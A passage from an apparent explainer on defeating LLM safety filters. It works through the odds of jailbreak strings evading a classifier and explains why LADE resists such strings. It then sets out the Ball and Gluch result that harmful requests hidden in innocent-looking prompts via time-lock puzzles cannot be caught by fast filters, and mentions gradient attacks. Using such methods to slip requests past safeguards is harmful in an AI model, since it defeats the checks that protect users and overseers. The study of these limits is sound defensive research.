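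In the example, suppose the attacker can fool the LLM on only half of the requests, but for each of those he can find three different strings that work. If each string has an independent 70 percent chance of getting past the classifier, the probability that at least one does is $1 - 0.3^3$, or 97.3 percent. He then succeeds on 48.6 percent of all requests instead of 35 percent. Without the classifier he would succeed on 50 percent, so almost all the remaining protection comes from the LLM.

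An attacker gains less when evading the safety check conflicts with getting the LLM to produce a harmful answer. Lee and colleagues think this conflict is why LADE did better than the classifiers in their test. To defeat LADE, a string has to keep the LLM's first-token probabilities unlike those for harmful prompts while making the same LLM begin a harmful answer. A separate classifier creates less conflict, because a string can change the classifier's score without much effect on the LLM.

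### Can a filter be too weak for the model it protects?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some LLMs, no filter that runs much faster than the LLM can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are easy to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. The creator of such a puzzle multiplies two large prime numbers to get $n$ and picks a starting number $r$. To find the solution, one squares $r$ a total of $t$ times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by $n$:

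$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

With $n = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator can take a shortcut because he knows that 77 is 7 × 11. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps, so he divides the exponent, $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, by 60 and keeps the remainder, 4. The solution is $2^4 = 16$. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody else knows a way to avoid the squarings. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

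The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to a puzzle as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the wording of an innocent prompt. A program could write innocent prompts by tossing a coin at each word to choose between two equally likely options. The attacker replaces the coin tosses with the bits of the puzzle and the encrypted request. These bits look random to anyone who can't solve the puzzle, so the prompt looks like any other the program might write. Ball and colleagues construct an LLM that recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter that has to finish much sooner than the LLM can't solve the puzzle.

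The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, a common but unproven assumption in cryptography. It also assumes that the filter's developer can query the LLM but can't use its weights, that there are many possible innocent prompts, and that the filter must accept nearly all of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their LLM may behave in a contrived way. They show that such a model can exist, but they don't show that current LLMs decode hidden requests.

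They also prove a version of this result for filters that judge responses, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the LLM. It applies when the harm in an answer is hard to recognize, as it might be in a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. It doesn't rule out a good filter for plainly harmful answers.

Gradient attacks exploit a different weakness, the sensitivity of the classifier's score to added tokens. In the theorem, the prompt contains nothing that a fast filter can detect, so even a filter with no fragile features would have to let it through. A filter with more computation could solve the puzzle. The theorem also doesn't cover a probe that reads the LLM's internal values, like the one in Anthropic's system, because the probe can use work that the LLM has already done. Making a classifier larger does not ensure that it resists gradient attacks.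 Llama Guard 4 has 1.5 times as many parameters as the LLM in the combined attack, and it missed every prompt.
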